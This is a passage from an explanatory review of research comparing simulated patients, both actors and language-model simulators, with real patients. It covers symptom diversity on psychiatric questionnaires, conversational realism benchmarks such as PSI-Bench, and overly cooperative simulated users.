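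Zeng and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the "know-do gap", the difference between what clinicians know they should do and what they do with a real patient. Another possible explanation is the program's design, because the way a simulated patient lets people respond can affect their scores. The program listed every possible physical examination, so clinicians only had to recognise the right ones and click on them. About three-quarters of the examinations they chose on the screen were unnecessary, compared with about half in the clinic. For the medical history, where they had to type a keyword to find a question, they did slightly worse on the screen than in the clinic.

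### How people talk in a test

Conversation analysts study recordings turn by turn to see what people do in a conversation. They therefore rely less on the opinions of participants, who tend to call simulations realistic when asked afterwards.

The linguist Elizabeth Stokoe compared real police interviews with role-played ones from police training. Officers in the role-plays performed the same actions, but "more elaborately, exaggeratedly or explicitly" (Stokoe, quoted by Bard and colleagues). For example, Atkins, Roberts and colleagues (2016) report in *Simulated consultations* that officers opening role-played interviews openly used instructions from their training manuals in a way that officers in real interviews did not. They suggest that this may have been for the benefit of whoever was marking. The stakes also differed, because nobody in a role-play could go to prison.

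Atkins and colleagues describe something similar in medical examinations, drawing partly on a three-year study of the test that British doctors take to become general practitioners. In an ordinary consultation, a doctor can show concern by pausing or looking up from the computer. An examiner may not notice that, so candidates express concern in words. They say "I understand how you feel" and "Can you tell me a bit more about…" much more often than doctors do in practice, and sometimes at odd points in the conversation. Candidates do between 67% and 77% of the talking in simulated consultations, more than doctors do in everyday ones.

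This would raise communication scores. A rater who counts expressions of empathy will find more of them in an examination, even if the doctor is no more empathetic than usual.

It can also change how candidates rank, because some are better at this way of talking than others. High-scoring candidates used 32% more of the stock phrases than weaker ones. Examiners complained that the phrases sounded formulaic from weaker candidates, while stronger candidates had learned to make them sound sincere by adding small hesitations and colloquial touches. Atkins and colleagues conclude that such examinations reward "the ability to voice a credible appearance" of professional communication. They argue that this may put doctors who trained abroad at a disadvantage, because examiners can hear an unfamiliar intonation as a lack of warmth. Many of these doctors regularly see patients in a second language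 they speak well, but the examination gives them no chance to show this skill.

Actors also have a kind of power that patients lack, because they know the diagnosis and how the case should unfold. In one set of 100 student examinations, they interrupted more often than real patients do. In the British test, examiners noticed actors making demands that patients usually would not.

Atkins and colleagues' article is a debate piece that draws on several studies, and it does not follow the same doctors from the examination into their own consulting rooms. It explains why scores might differ but doesn't show how much any one habit matters. The explanation only partly fits the Swedish vets. They sought collaboration and asked permission to persuade much less often on the farm, and these are the sort of explicit moves people make for an assessor. But they also repeated back what clients said more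 than twice as often with real farmers, and praised or encouraged them more, which is the opposite of what exaggeration for an assessor would produce. The gap between the settings was similar for trained and untrained vets on nearly every measure, so the vets can't simply have been reciting what they had learned in the workshops.

### What the scores are good for

These studies compare what psychotherapy researchers call "therapist competency" and "therapy quality". *The concise measurement of clinical communication skills* defines the first as skill shown under controlled conditions, such as a role-play, and the second as how well the therapist delivers treatment in real sessions. *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training* recommends role-plays for assessing the outcome of training, but says that the only direct way to assess therapy quality is to evaluate the treatment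 sessions themselves.

SP scores are best suited to comparisons under equal conditions. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* used the same actor, playing a patient with panic disorder and depression, for every therapist because a therapist's competence varies from one real patient to the next. Examinations use SPs for the same reason. Equal conditions also make it easier to see whether a group improves with training, as Liness and colleagues' trainees did on both measures.

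Ranking individuals is riskier. Bard and colleagues suggest using role-plays to decide which vets need more coaching before they see clients. A mistake there does little harm, since somebody gets coaching they didn't need or misses some that would have helped. Correlations as low as those Decker and colleagues found would make it hard to justify refusing someone a licence because of a single role-play. Several role-plays with different cases would give a steadier score, but candidates who are good at examinations would still have an advantage.

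SP scores are a poor guide to clinicians' absolute level of performance in practice, and researchers can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount. The vets' partnership ratings were about a point higher with actors than in practice, while the participants in Porto scored slightly lower with actors than with patients. The size and even the direction of the correction depend on the clinicians, the setting and the scoring method, so researchers need recordings with real patients to find it. Similarly, a developer who wanted to know how often a chatbot fails real users would need records of its conversations with them to correct its score with simulated users.

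This problem affects pass marks. The professional network for trainers in motivational interviewing accepts recordings as evidence of skill, and Bard and colleagues point out that applicants who can't submit role-plays may be at a disadvantage if the same threshold applies to everyone. They propose a higher threshold for role-plays than for real consultations. In their study, vets in the top group for real consultations scored below the standard experts recommend, yet their clients made more remarks in favour of change than the clients of untrained vets.

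## How much simulated patients differ from one another

Two people with equally severe depression can have quite different symptoms. One may lie awake all night with no appetite, while the other sleeps and eats normally but feels worthless and thinks about dying. A suicide-risk classifier needs training examples of both. Ratings of single portrayals and clinicians' scores cannot show whether a set of simulated patients includes both.

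Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and Simon Fraser University measured this variety directly in *The Average Patient* (2026). They had 17 language models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients and compared the answers item by item with those of real people from eight samples. The real PHQ-9 answers came from 41,714 adults who took part in NHANES, a US health survey, between 2005 and 2023.

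Each model filled in every questionnaire 50 times under each of nine prompts. Eight prompts gave a one-line persona with a severity from mild to severe, such as "You are a person living with moderately severe depression". Four of these also warned that questionnaires contain checks for exaggeration. The ninth described an ordinary adult with no mental health condition.

### Comparing people with equal totals

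The researchers compared simulated patients with real people who had the same total score, or nearly the same total on the longer questionnaires. A model playing a depressed patient scores far higher than most survey respondents, and people with high totals have more symptoms, so comparing people regardless of their totals would confuse how ill they are with which symptoms they have. The total also limits how much people's answers can differ. Only one set of PHQ-9 answers adds up to 27, so any two people with that total gave identical answers, whereas 13,051 sets add up to 18.

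They define diversity as the expected distance between two randomly chosen members of a group who have the same total. The distance is the difference between their answers on each item, ignoring the sign, added up over all the items:

distance = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |x₉ − y₉|

Here is an invented example with four people who all score 18.

| PHQ-9 item | Real person A | Real person B | Difference | Simulated patient C | Simulated patient D | Difference |
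|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Low mood | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sleep problems | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tiredness | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Appetite problems | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Feeling like a failure | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Poor concentration | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
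| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 18 | 8 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Unlike A, B has thoughts of death or self-harm, a difference the totals don't show. C and D have these thoughts, and every other symptom, on more than half the days.

The researchers' results were close to this example. Among real respondents with totals from 15 to 24, the average distance was 7.35. For the models, it ranged from 0.83 (GPT-5.2) to 2.43 (GPT-4o).

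### The information budget

If a developer runs the same persona 10,000 times, how many different patients come out? *The Average Patient* answers with what it calls an information budget. Simulated patients can differ for only two reasons: they had different personas, or the model's answers were partly random. In symbols:

H(X) ≤ H(Π) + H(X₁ | Π) + … + H(X₉ | Π)

H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely options has two. X is the completed form, Π (capital pi) is the persona, and H(X₁ | Π) is the randomness left in the first answer once the persona is fixed. The variety of the forms can't exceed the variety of the personas plus the total randomness left in the individual answers once the persona is fixed.

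A persona that names one of four severities adds at most two bits of variety. The models' answers to each item added little more, with an average entropy of 0.29 to 0.73 bits per item, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for real people with the same totals. At 0.5 bits per item, nine items give 4.5 bits, equivalent to 2^4.5, or about 23, equally likely forms. The same calculation gives between 6 and 97 forms for the 17 models and roughly 1,300 to 12,500 for people. These figures are approximate because they rest on 50 forms per severity, and small samples make entropy look lower than it is. But the samples of people were the same size, so this can't explain such a large gap. Most of the developer's 10,000 patients would give the same answers as another patient in the set.

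Longer personas raise the limit on how much simulated patients can differ, but only through details that affect their answers. A job and a recent divorce add nothing to the variety of symptoms if the model fills in the form the same way regardless. In a test using 400 client descriptions from CACTUS, a published counselling simulator, the descriptions carried up to 8.6 bits of information, enough for every client to answer differently. Only 43% to 68% of the models' sets of answers were distinct, compared with 97% to 98% for the same number of real people with the same totals. This is a reason for caution about projects such as VERA-MH, whose personas combine many randomly assigned traits, because personas can be much more varied than the symptoms of the patients they produce.

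### The average-patient hypothesis

The budget limits how much simulated patients can vary, but it doesn't predict their answers. To predict those, the researchers propose the average-patient hypothesis. For any given condition and severity, each question has a typical level, and under this hypothesis the model simply picks that level. For example, a simulated patient with "moderate" depression would score 2 on sleep, appetite and every other item.

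Suppose the model departs from the typical level on any one item with probability at most ε. On a questionnaire with K items scored from 0 to m, the average distance between two patients with the same persona is then at most 2mKε. If the typical level of every item is above zero, a patient has every symptom with probability at least 1 − Kε. With ε at 5%, the average distance on the PHQ-9 would be at most 2 × 3 × 9 × 0.05 = 2.7, and at least 55% of patients would have all nine symptoms.

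Ten of the models output the probability of each possible answer, so the researchers could test the hypothesis by asking about one item at a time. The most likely answer was the predicted level (1 for mild, 2 for moderate, 3 for severe) on 63% to 85% of items, depending on the model. Among real people with comparable totals, the figure was 48% to 56%. The strict version of the hypothesis, that every PHQ-9 item gets the same level, is therefore wrong, but it describes the models considerably better than it describes people.

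### How alike the simulated patients were

At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of their responses, compared with 47% to 60% of real people with the same totals. People answered "not at all" to 10% to 15% of the items, while the models gave that answer to 0% to 4.5%.

The other questionnaires gave similar results, though the size of the gap varied. The table covers every questionnaire total for which the researchers could find enough matching real people. Ranges are across the 17 models.

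| Questionnaire | Real respondents | How many times more varied real people were | People reporting every symptom | Simulated patients reporting every symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (depression) | 41,714 US adults | 3.5–11.2 | 25% | 40–86% |
| PHQ-9 (depression) | 2,359 older Chinese adults in a depression trial | 3.2–8.2 | 22% | 31–89% |
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | 31,132 US adults | 3.9–10.7 | 45% | 71–100% |
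| K6 (distress) | 82,339 US adults | 2.5–10.0 | 63% | 83–100% |
| PHQ-15 (physical symptoms) | 2,025 UK adults | 2.1–5.4 | 41% | 2–58% |
| OCI-R (obsessions and compulsions) | 1,406 UK adults | 2.0–4.2 | 51% | 5–98% |
| ITQ (post-traumatic stress) | 2,025 UK adults | 1.5–4.3 | 74% | 81–100% |
| EDE-Q (eating disorders) | 2,090 Mexican adults | 2.7–5.5 | 18% | 71–100% |

Most of these people were survey respondents, but the Chinese trial gives some evidence that patients in treatment are no more alike. Its participants all had depression and high blood pressure, and they reported all nine symptoms less often than NHANES respondents with the same totals (2.5% compared with 5.0%). They were also three to eight times more varied than the models. Some of the variety among real people must come from careless or hasty answers, which a simulator shouldn't copy, but the study doesn't show how much.

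On the questionnaires about physical symptoms and about obsessions, many models did leave symptoms out, and these tended to be the unusual ones. Real people reported fainting spells in 76% of cases, while simulated patients with the same total scores reported them in 21%. This fits the hypothesis, since an unusual symptom is typically absent. Simulated patients can therefore be too uniform both by having all the common symptoms and by lacking the rare ones.

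The ninth PHQ-9 item, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, matters most for a suicide-risk classifier. About 43% of real respondents with totals from 15 to 24 reported such thoughts, compared with 60% to 100% of simulated patients, depending on the model. The persona could also bring the rate below that of real respondents. In a test of seven models, patients based on the CACTUS descriptions reported such thoughts in 0% to 20% of cases at the same totals. A developer could therefore unintentionally generate a set of depressed patients in which nearly all or almost none report such thoughts.

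### Which symptoms go together

Diversity depends only on how often each answer occurs on each item, so two groups can be equally diverse even if different symptoms occur together in them. The researchers therefore measured the correlations between symptoms separately, again among respondents with equal totals. When the total is fixed, more of one symptom means less of the others, so most correlations are slightly negative. But in real people, sleep problems and tiredness had a positive correlation of 0.08, while those with poorer concentration tended to report less low mood (−0.22). Both relationships were weaker in the models, with median correlations of −0.03 and −0.04 respectively.

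Across all 36 pairs of symptoms, the correlations in the models' answers scored 0.13 to 0.61 for similarity to the national pattern, where 1 is a perfect match. Samples of real people of the same size scored 0.53 to 0.77, so the models had reproduced part of the pattern. When the researchers randomly changed the models' answers until they varied as much as people's, the scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.12, which shows that random noise can make simulated patients differ without making them differ in the way people do.

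Shen and Han (2026), in a workshop paper summarised in *The Average Patient*, reached a compatible result by a different method. They gave severity personas to four open-weight models and compared the structure of their PHQ-9 and GAD-7 answers with that of survey respondents. The models' answers were highly consistent from item to item, which is usually a good sign in a questionnaire. But they failed a test of scalar invariance, which checks whether members of two groups with the same underlying severity would give the same average answer to each item. Most PHQ-9 items worked differently in models and people, so a total of 15 can't be assumed to indicate the same severity in a simulated patient as in a real one.

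*Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas* reports a related mismatch on the CES-D, another depression scale. Four commercial models answered some items differently for male and female personas, but the differences did not follow the pattern in human data. Mismatches like these could mislead a classifier that infers one symptom from others, and a screening model that the Notre Dame team trained on simulated answers was badly calibrated.

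### Sicker than the label

If a model gives every PHQ-9 item the typical level for the stated severity, the totals should be near 9 for mild, 18 for moderate and 27 for severe depression. Totals of 9 and 27 are the highest in the mild and severe bands, and 18 is above the moderate band. The hypothesis therefore predicts that patients will score at or above the top of the band for their stated severity, and the models' patients often scored above it.

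| Severity in the persona | PHQ-9 band | Total predicted by the hypothesis | Median total from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 18 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | no single level | 21 |
| Severe | 20–27 | 27 | 25 |

When the prompt contained no warning about exaggeration, 61% to 100% of responses for the three labels below "severe" scored above the assigned band, depending on the model. Phi-4's "mild" patients had a median total of 17, which is moderately severe. GPT-4.1's had a median of 9, and only 28% of them scored above the mild band. The warning reduced the overshoot, but about half of the median model's responses were still too high.

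The labels are part of the problem because "mild depression" is also a diagnosis. Depression is usually diagnosed at a total of 10 or more, so a model could reasonably give a patient with that diagnosis a 12. To test this, the researchers described only a mild effect on daily life, without using the word "depression" or naming a severity. The two models they tried still gave totals above the mild band in 94% and 98% of responses. Developers who use the persona's severity as the correct answer will therefore mislabel many patients, and may blame an assessment tool for the simulated patient's errors.

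### People who pretend to be ill

People who imitate an illness may also produce an average patient, in which case the problem would come from imitation rather than from language models. The researchers checked this with public data from Boskovic and Giromini, who had university students fill in the PCL-5, a list of 20 post-traumatic symptoms scored from 0 to 4. Of the students, 69 had had a psychological or physical injury, and 46 were uninjured and answered honestly. Another 39 were uninjured but pretended to be injured, in a scenario where an injury would reduce their tuition fees. The 17 models then played the same three roles.

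The human pretenders answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with similar totals. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 1.03, so there may be no difference. Models playing an injured student gave that answer at most 0.37 times as often as injured students with similar totals. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between items, found that the human pretenders avoided "not at all" somewhat, but every model avoided it more. Fifteen of the 17 models also exaggerated when playing a pretender, giving higher totals than they did as a genuine patient, while the human pretenders' totals were about the same as the injured students'.

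People can apparently imitate an illness and still leave symptoms out. How far the models fall short of them is less certain, because there were only 39 pretenders, all from one study, and the models' totals were so high that few injured students could serve as a comparison. Each model's 60 forms were matched with 14 to 24 students, and one student was used as many as 18 times. The result also depends on the measure. When the gap is measured in percentage points instead of ratios, within the range of totals common among the pretenders, only Claude Haiku 4.5 has a significantly larger gap than the people did.

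The comparison is also weak evidence about trained SPs, because the pretenders had no script and each imagined their own injury. SPs with the same script resemble one another by design, so a school that wants more variety has to write more cases.

### Simulated populations

Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, studied simulated patients whose personas did not specify severity. Keough tested four inexpensive models, including GLM-4.7, a later version of the model that wrote MindGuard's training data. The models completed the PHQ-8, which leaves out the PHQ-9's item on suicidal thoughts, because that item might have triggered refusals. Each persona stated a race, gender identity, income level and relationship status, and the prompt instructed the models to follow the statistical likelihood of symptoms in that demographic group. Keough ran all 120 combinations 30 times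 per model in each of two wordings, which gave 28,800 completed forms.

The average total was 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that Keough could compare with NHANES. Among cisgender personas, the group with the best benchmark, 18.2% reached the screening threshold of 10, compared with 7.5% of US adults. None of their 14,400 forms reached 20, the start of the severe range, though about one in 170 adults does. More than half of the totals fell between 5 and 9, compared with only 15% of adults' scores, so the simulated population had too few people who were well.

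Part of the excess may come from the choice of benchmark. People tend to score higher when they fill in the form at a clinic than in a household survey, and Keough estimates that about half of the excess would remain if the benchmark were ordinary primary care patients. Depression has also become more common since most of the NHANES data were collected. Using the 2021 to 2023 survey reduces the excess by about a point, but every group still scores too high.

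The simulation also got differences between groups wrong. Black adults averaged 0.33 points more than White adults in the survey but 0.13 points less in the simulation, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. A developer who used these patients to check whether a system treats racial groups equally would be testing on data that lacks a disparity present in the population.

None of this was visible in single cases. Of the forms with a total score of at least 10, 97.3% met a basic diagnostic rule, which requires low mood or loss of interest on more than half the days. Keough estimates that about 90% would have met it by chance, so the models did better than chance on the kind of check a reviewer might apply to one patient.

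Models can produce the missing severe cases when the persona calls for them. Both studies included GPT-4o-mini, and in *The Average Patient* the models' median total was 25 when the persona was described as "severe". Developers can avoid this gap by setting the mix of severities themselves, as VERA-MH's clinicians did with levels of suicide risk, but the patients within each level would still be too similar to one another.

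Keough's audit repeats one fixed persona many times, so it can't show whether simulated individuals vary as much as real ones, and Keough withdrew an earlier claim that they vary too little. Two runs of the same prompt differed by less than two points in total score on average. That was often enough to cross the edge of a severity band, so the runs ended in different bands about a third of the time. Given the information budget, we would expect small random changes like these around one typical patient.

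### Milder eating disorders

*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a richer persona produces a more individual patient, using five published cases of real people with eating disorders. Their EDE-Q scores ranged from 2.64 to 5.25 on a scale from 0 to 6. Six models played each patient about 50 times, working from the full case description, from the clinical features alone, or from little more than a diagnosis and some numbers.

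With the full descriptions, the models overshot the real scores by an average of 0.7 to 1.8 points. Their scores for the most severe case were within half a point of the real one, but those for the mildest were 1.4 to 2.7 points too high. This made five quite different patients look similar. The patients' real scores had a spread of 2.6 points, while the spread of any one model's average scores was between 0.2 points (Llama 3.3) and 1.3 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The models distinguished the patients by how strictly they dieted, but gave nearly everyone the highest marks for body dissatisfaction and preoccupation with weight, a result Haase and colleagues call a "missing middle".

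The amount of detail in the persona accounted for only 1% of the variation in scores. Most of the information in a full case history evidently did not affect the questionnaire answers.

The models were also extremely consistent, giving exactly the same answer for a persona in every run on 30% of the items. SP trainers aim for such consistency, but here the models also gave much the same answers for different patients. Five cases, with one real score each, are too few to show how common this is across eating disorders, but the result agrees with the larger comparison in *The Average Patient*, where Mexican adults' EDE-Q answers were about three to five times more varied than the models'.

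### From questionnaires to conversations

A questionnaire covers every symptom, but people writing to a chatbot mention whatever is on their mind. A model that ticks "more than half the days" nine times could still write varied messages, or it could write nearly identical ones for patients whose questionnaires differ. Questionnaire results are therefore indirect evidence about chat data.

The Notre Dame team came closer to conversation by interviewing simulated patients. An automated interviewer asked fixed questions about the nine PHQ-9 symptoms, and seven models answered each in one to three sentences. Another model then rated the symptoms from the transcript. When the persona gave only a severity, the rater found all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in at least 97.5% of interviews, compared with 49% to 85% for real survey respondents with the same total scores. Five graduate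 students without clinical training read 14 of these transcripts and also found all eight symptoms in every one.

Interviews make patients seem more alike, because short spoken answers lose detail. To account for this, the researchers also had models express the answers of real survey respondents in interviews. Those interviews were still 2.9 to 4.6 times more varied than interviews where the models were given only a severity level, so simulated patients are too similar in conversation as well as on questionnaires. However, the interviewer asked about every symptom in turn, and nobody measured which symptoms the simulated patients would have mentioned unprompted.

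None of these studies tested the most capable models of late 2026. Haase and colleagues included GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than most models in *The Average Patient*, and both models had the same problem with milder cases. In *The Average Patient*, newer and larger models were not reliably more varied. GPT-5.2 had the least variety on the PHQ-9, and the older GPT-4o had the most. Letting a model reason before it answered corrected some of the totals. GPT-5-mini placed 52% of its PHQ-9 totals in the intended band with minimal reasoning and 98% at its default setting. But its diversity rose only from 1.31 to 1.49, whereas real people with the same totals would have scored about 7.

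## How simulated clients talk and change during a conversation

A safety classifier reads messages, so what it learns depends on how simulated patients write and change during a conversation. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) measured both in simulated patients with depression. They gave language models the profiles of people from existing conversations and compared what the models wrote with what those people had said.

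### From profile to score

The human data consist of 1,398 conversations between someone seeking help and a helper. Of these, 923 are online chats between crowdworkers, and 475 are transcripts of counselling or motivational interviewing. Each has a profile covering the help-seeker's situation, the severity of each symptom, suicidal thoughts and resistance to support. A model played a patient with the same profile for at most 16 turns, while gpt-oss-20b played the counsellor.

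Hoang and colleagues tested seven models in two frameworks, Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh. A framework is the set of instructions and checks built around a model. Patient-Ψ, which PatientAct's annotators also rated, describes the patient as a set of linked beliefs, thoughts, emotions and behaviours. Roleplay-doh gives the model rules drawn from experts' feedback and makes it check and revise each reply against them.

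PSI-Bench has five measures. The first tracks the stages of therapy, using a language model to label each patient message as "problem" (distress or feeling stuck), "transition" (starting to reflect), "change" (new understanding, hope or planning) or filler. The second is whether each message is positive, negative or neutral. The third is lexical diversity, the average number of words a patient uses before the share of distinct words falls to 72%. The fourth is the length of messages and sentences. The fifth counts three kinds of depression marker: absolute words such as "always", words linked to low mood, and hesitations such as "um".

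Hoang and colleagues measured length in single messages, and vocabulary and markers across whole conversations. For stage and mood, they compared populations by the share of all patients in each category at each turn. They converted every measure to a similarity score from 0 to 100. For example, a simulator that writes messages and sentences twice as long as people do scores 50 on length.

### Long messages and early insight

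| Measure | People | Simulated patients (14 combinations of model and framework) |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 18 | 64–319 |
| Words per sentence | 9 | 15–28 |
| Lexical diversity, average | 66 | 58–118 |
| Lexical diversity, standard deviation | 24 | 7–10 |
| Messages with a depression marker | 34% | 50–93% |
| Depression markers per 1,000 words | 24 | 6–22 |

Nearly all the simulators had a richer vocabulary than people, and all of them varied much less from one patient to the next. Depression markers also appeared in a larger share of the simulators' messages, mostly because those messages were longer. Hoang and colleagues instead conclude that people concentrate the markers in fewer messages. But if people scattered 24 markers per 1,000 words at random over 18-word messages, about 35% of the messages would contain at least one, almost exactly the observed figure. The wordiest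 simulator used only 6.6 markers per 1,000 words, but at 319 words a message, random scattering would put at least one in 88% of its messages, close to the observed 90%.

Simulated patients differ most strikingly from human patients in how their conversations develop. Almost everyone starts by describing a problem, and more than 40% of the human patients were still doing so at every turn up to the sixteenth. The simulated patients began to move on around the third turn, and messages showing reflection or change increased quickly. Their mood was mostly negative at first and increasingly positive by the fourth turn. The human patients' mood shifted less. At any turn, 30% to 50% of them wrote something neutral, while the simulated patients wrote almost nothing neutral after the first turn.

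Some of this haste may come from the model that played the counsellor. In one published example, a parent is afraid of losing custody. The counsellor's first reply asks the parent to picture "a small step toward feeling more grounded", and the next asks about moments of calm. Anyone who answers such questions politely will seem to be making progress. A second counsellor model gave similar results, but the people in the human conversations were talking to other people, so having a model as counsellor may still explain some of the difference.

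### Framework, model and size

Overall similarity scores ranged from 33 to 62. Patient-Ψ scored higher than Roleplay-doh with six of the seven models and almost the same with the seventh, and its average score was about eight points higher. Larger models were not reliably better. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss scored higher than the 120-billion version in both frameworks, while the smaller Llama model did better than the larger one in one framework and worse in the other.

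The framework therefore mattered more than model size. Hoang and colleagues also say that the framework mattered more than the choice of model, but their scores don't support this. The best and worst models were 15 points apart within Patient-Ψ and 22 points apart within Roleplay-doh. Llama models did best and OpenAI's models did worst, so a developer has reason to compare models as well as frameworks.

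Twenty mental health professionals, mostly psychologists and social workers, then judged pairs of simulated patients. The majority preferred the patient from the higher-ranked simulator in 92% of cases, and their agreement with the ranking was 0.82 after correction for chance. The professionals agreed only moderately with one another, at 0.43. They called the less realistic patients too polished and too self-aware.

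The test was also fairly easy, because the two simulators were always at least four ranks apart. The professionals read only the first three patient messages, so their preferences aren't evidence of how well a simulator follows the course of a 16-turn conversation. Before choosing, they had read the human conversation for that profile as a guide to style. Their agreement with PSI-Bench therefore shows only that it can identify which patient is more like its human examples, not that those examples are like real patients.

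### Actors as the standard

Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the human conversations are acted or crowd-sourced, not real therapy. They point out that mental health education accepts such substitutes, including SPs.

But research on SPs suggests that the people in the acted conversations may have been more explicit than real patients. Psychiatrists found actors' symptoms more obvious than those of real patients, and people in role-plays tend to spell out what they would normally leave implicit. If so, real patients are even less explicit than these conversations show, and the simulators are further from them than their scores suggest.

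Crowdworkers may write shorter, more neutral messages than real users do, because someone completing an online task has little reason to write at length or become upset. A simulator that wrote longer, more distressed messages would score lower when compared with crowdworkers, even if real users wrote the same way.

The human data also mix typed chats with transcribed speech. Hesitations such as "um" and "you know" make up nearly half of the human depression markers, but few people type them to a chatbot. Combining three datasets probably also adds variety to the human vocabulary. The measure of lexical diversity is less stable for short texts, and most of the human texts are short. The simulators' lack of variety may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

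### Comparisons with recorded therapy

Recordings of real treatment would be a better standard, and in one comparison with them, the simulated turns were shorter than the real ones. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) examined prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients recount the trauma in detail. It compared 200 real conversations, recorded with the participants' consent, with 200 written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaged over patients and therapists, turns were 69 words long in the real conversations and 23 in the simulated ones, with standard deviations of 136 and 19 words. Real patients sometimes spoke in long monologues, while the researchers had kept the model's turns short. Whether simulated patients are wordier than people therefore depends on the instructions and the purpose of the conversation.

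Simulated clients may write longer messages than real clients even when told to be brief. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to play chatbot users who write casually, say things like "idk" and keep personal details private. They compared its 240 conversations with HOPE, a set of counselling transcripts. The model's messages were longer than the clients' turns and had a richer vocabulary, more hedging, more negative words and more absolute words.

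HOPE is also one of the three datasets used in PSI-Bench. Wang, Keedy and colleagues call its transcripts real, while Hoang and colleagues describe all their human conversations as acted or crowd-sourced. The two studies also disagree about absolute words. In PSI-Bench, 13 of the 14 simulators used them less often than people did for the same amount of text. The studies used different word lists, but the disagreement suggests that the wording of simulated patients depends heavily on the model and the prompt.

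The studies agree more on what simulated patients talk about. A model reading the conversations could infer about nine of 21 personal attributes for both the users simulated by Claude and the HOPE clients, but not the same ones. It found evidence of how depressed the person was in 86% of the simulated conversations and 27% of the real ones. It found evidence of the person's sex in 25% of the simulated conversations and 86% of the real ones, and of their age in 47% and 88%. The HOPE clients revealed more about their lives in passing, while the simulated users kept to their symptoms. This fits the lack of neutral messages in PSI-Bench. The simulated users' prompt probably contributed, since it told Claude that it was going through a difficult period and that its distress score determined its mood.

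The evidence on how clients' emotions change during a session is more mixed. *Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 58 online videos of cognitive behavioural therapy with ten samples of 58 simulated sessions each from CACTUS. The study scored the emotional tone of clients' words throughout each session, then tested whether the tone of different clients rose and fell together. On the scale from negative to positive, the average correlation was 0.22 between two simulated clients and 0.02 between two clients on video, so the simulated clients followed a somewhat similar emotional course. They also returned to their usual tone faster after an upset than the clients on video did. But their tone varied at least as much within a session.

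This contrasts with Wang, Keedy and colleagues' finding that simulated users' emotions were far steadier than those of HOPE clients. Part of that gap may be an artefact of their scoring method, which averaged the emotional ratings of the words in each message. Such averages fluctuate more when messages are short, as the HOPE clients' were. Some of the clients in the videos were also probably actors, since the search terms used to find the videos included "CBT role play".

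The clinical recordings offer the least support for the idea that simulated patients recover too fast. BN and colleagues found no significant difference between real and simulated patients in how distress ratings changed during a session (p = 0.07) or in how far emotions subsided (p = 0.10). This doesn't prove that the two groups matched, and prolonged exposure is designed to reduce distress, so a model that knows the treatment could be following its plan. BN and colleagues also misread significant results for emotional engagement and the handling of avoidance as signs of close alignment. On the test they used, a significant result means that the real and simulated conversations differ.

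### Users who are too easy to help

A simulated patient may improve quickly because the model agrees to whatever its conversation partner suggests. The clearest measurements of excessive cooperation come from outside health. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o, prompted to act as a user, with UserLM-8b, a small model they trained on the user's side of about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations.

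In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o dropped the user role and offered an answer 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b. In another test, the assistant couldn't answer a question and suggested a different topic. GPT-4o stuck to its original question 71% of the time, compared with 95% for UserLM-8b. GPT-4o also almost never ended a conversation at the point where the real user had.

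Cooperative simulated users can make an assistant look better than it is. Naous and colleagues used both simulators to test the same assistant on 65 maths and programming problems. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Cooperation may not explain the whole 17-point gap. UserLM-8b often added demands missing from the original task, such as a name for a function, and a mistaken demand could make the assistant fail a problem it would otherwise have solved. No real users attempted the same problems, so the assistant's score with real users is unknown.

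In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) say that simulated patients tend to be "instantly cured" after a few turns. They give this as a reason for their study, but what they measured was consistency, using a language model to judge whether each line fitted the persona. When three small models played patients, 66% to 86% of their lines passed. A line can fail because the patient recovers without reason, but also because the patient gets a detail wrong, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may penalise justified changes too. The scores therefore can't show how often the patients were too cooperative.

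### Instruction tuning, safety training and design

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests and give helpful answers. A model trained this way may keep acting helpful even when it plays someone who needs help. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Naous and colleagues trained user models from both base models, which have only learned to predict text, and instruction-tuned versions. After this training, the models that started as base models predicted real users' messages better than the others, although they had predicted them worse before it. Instruction tuning seems to make it harder for a model to learn how users write, but the experiment did not test whether it causes excessive cooperation or early recovery.

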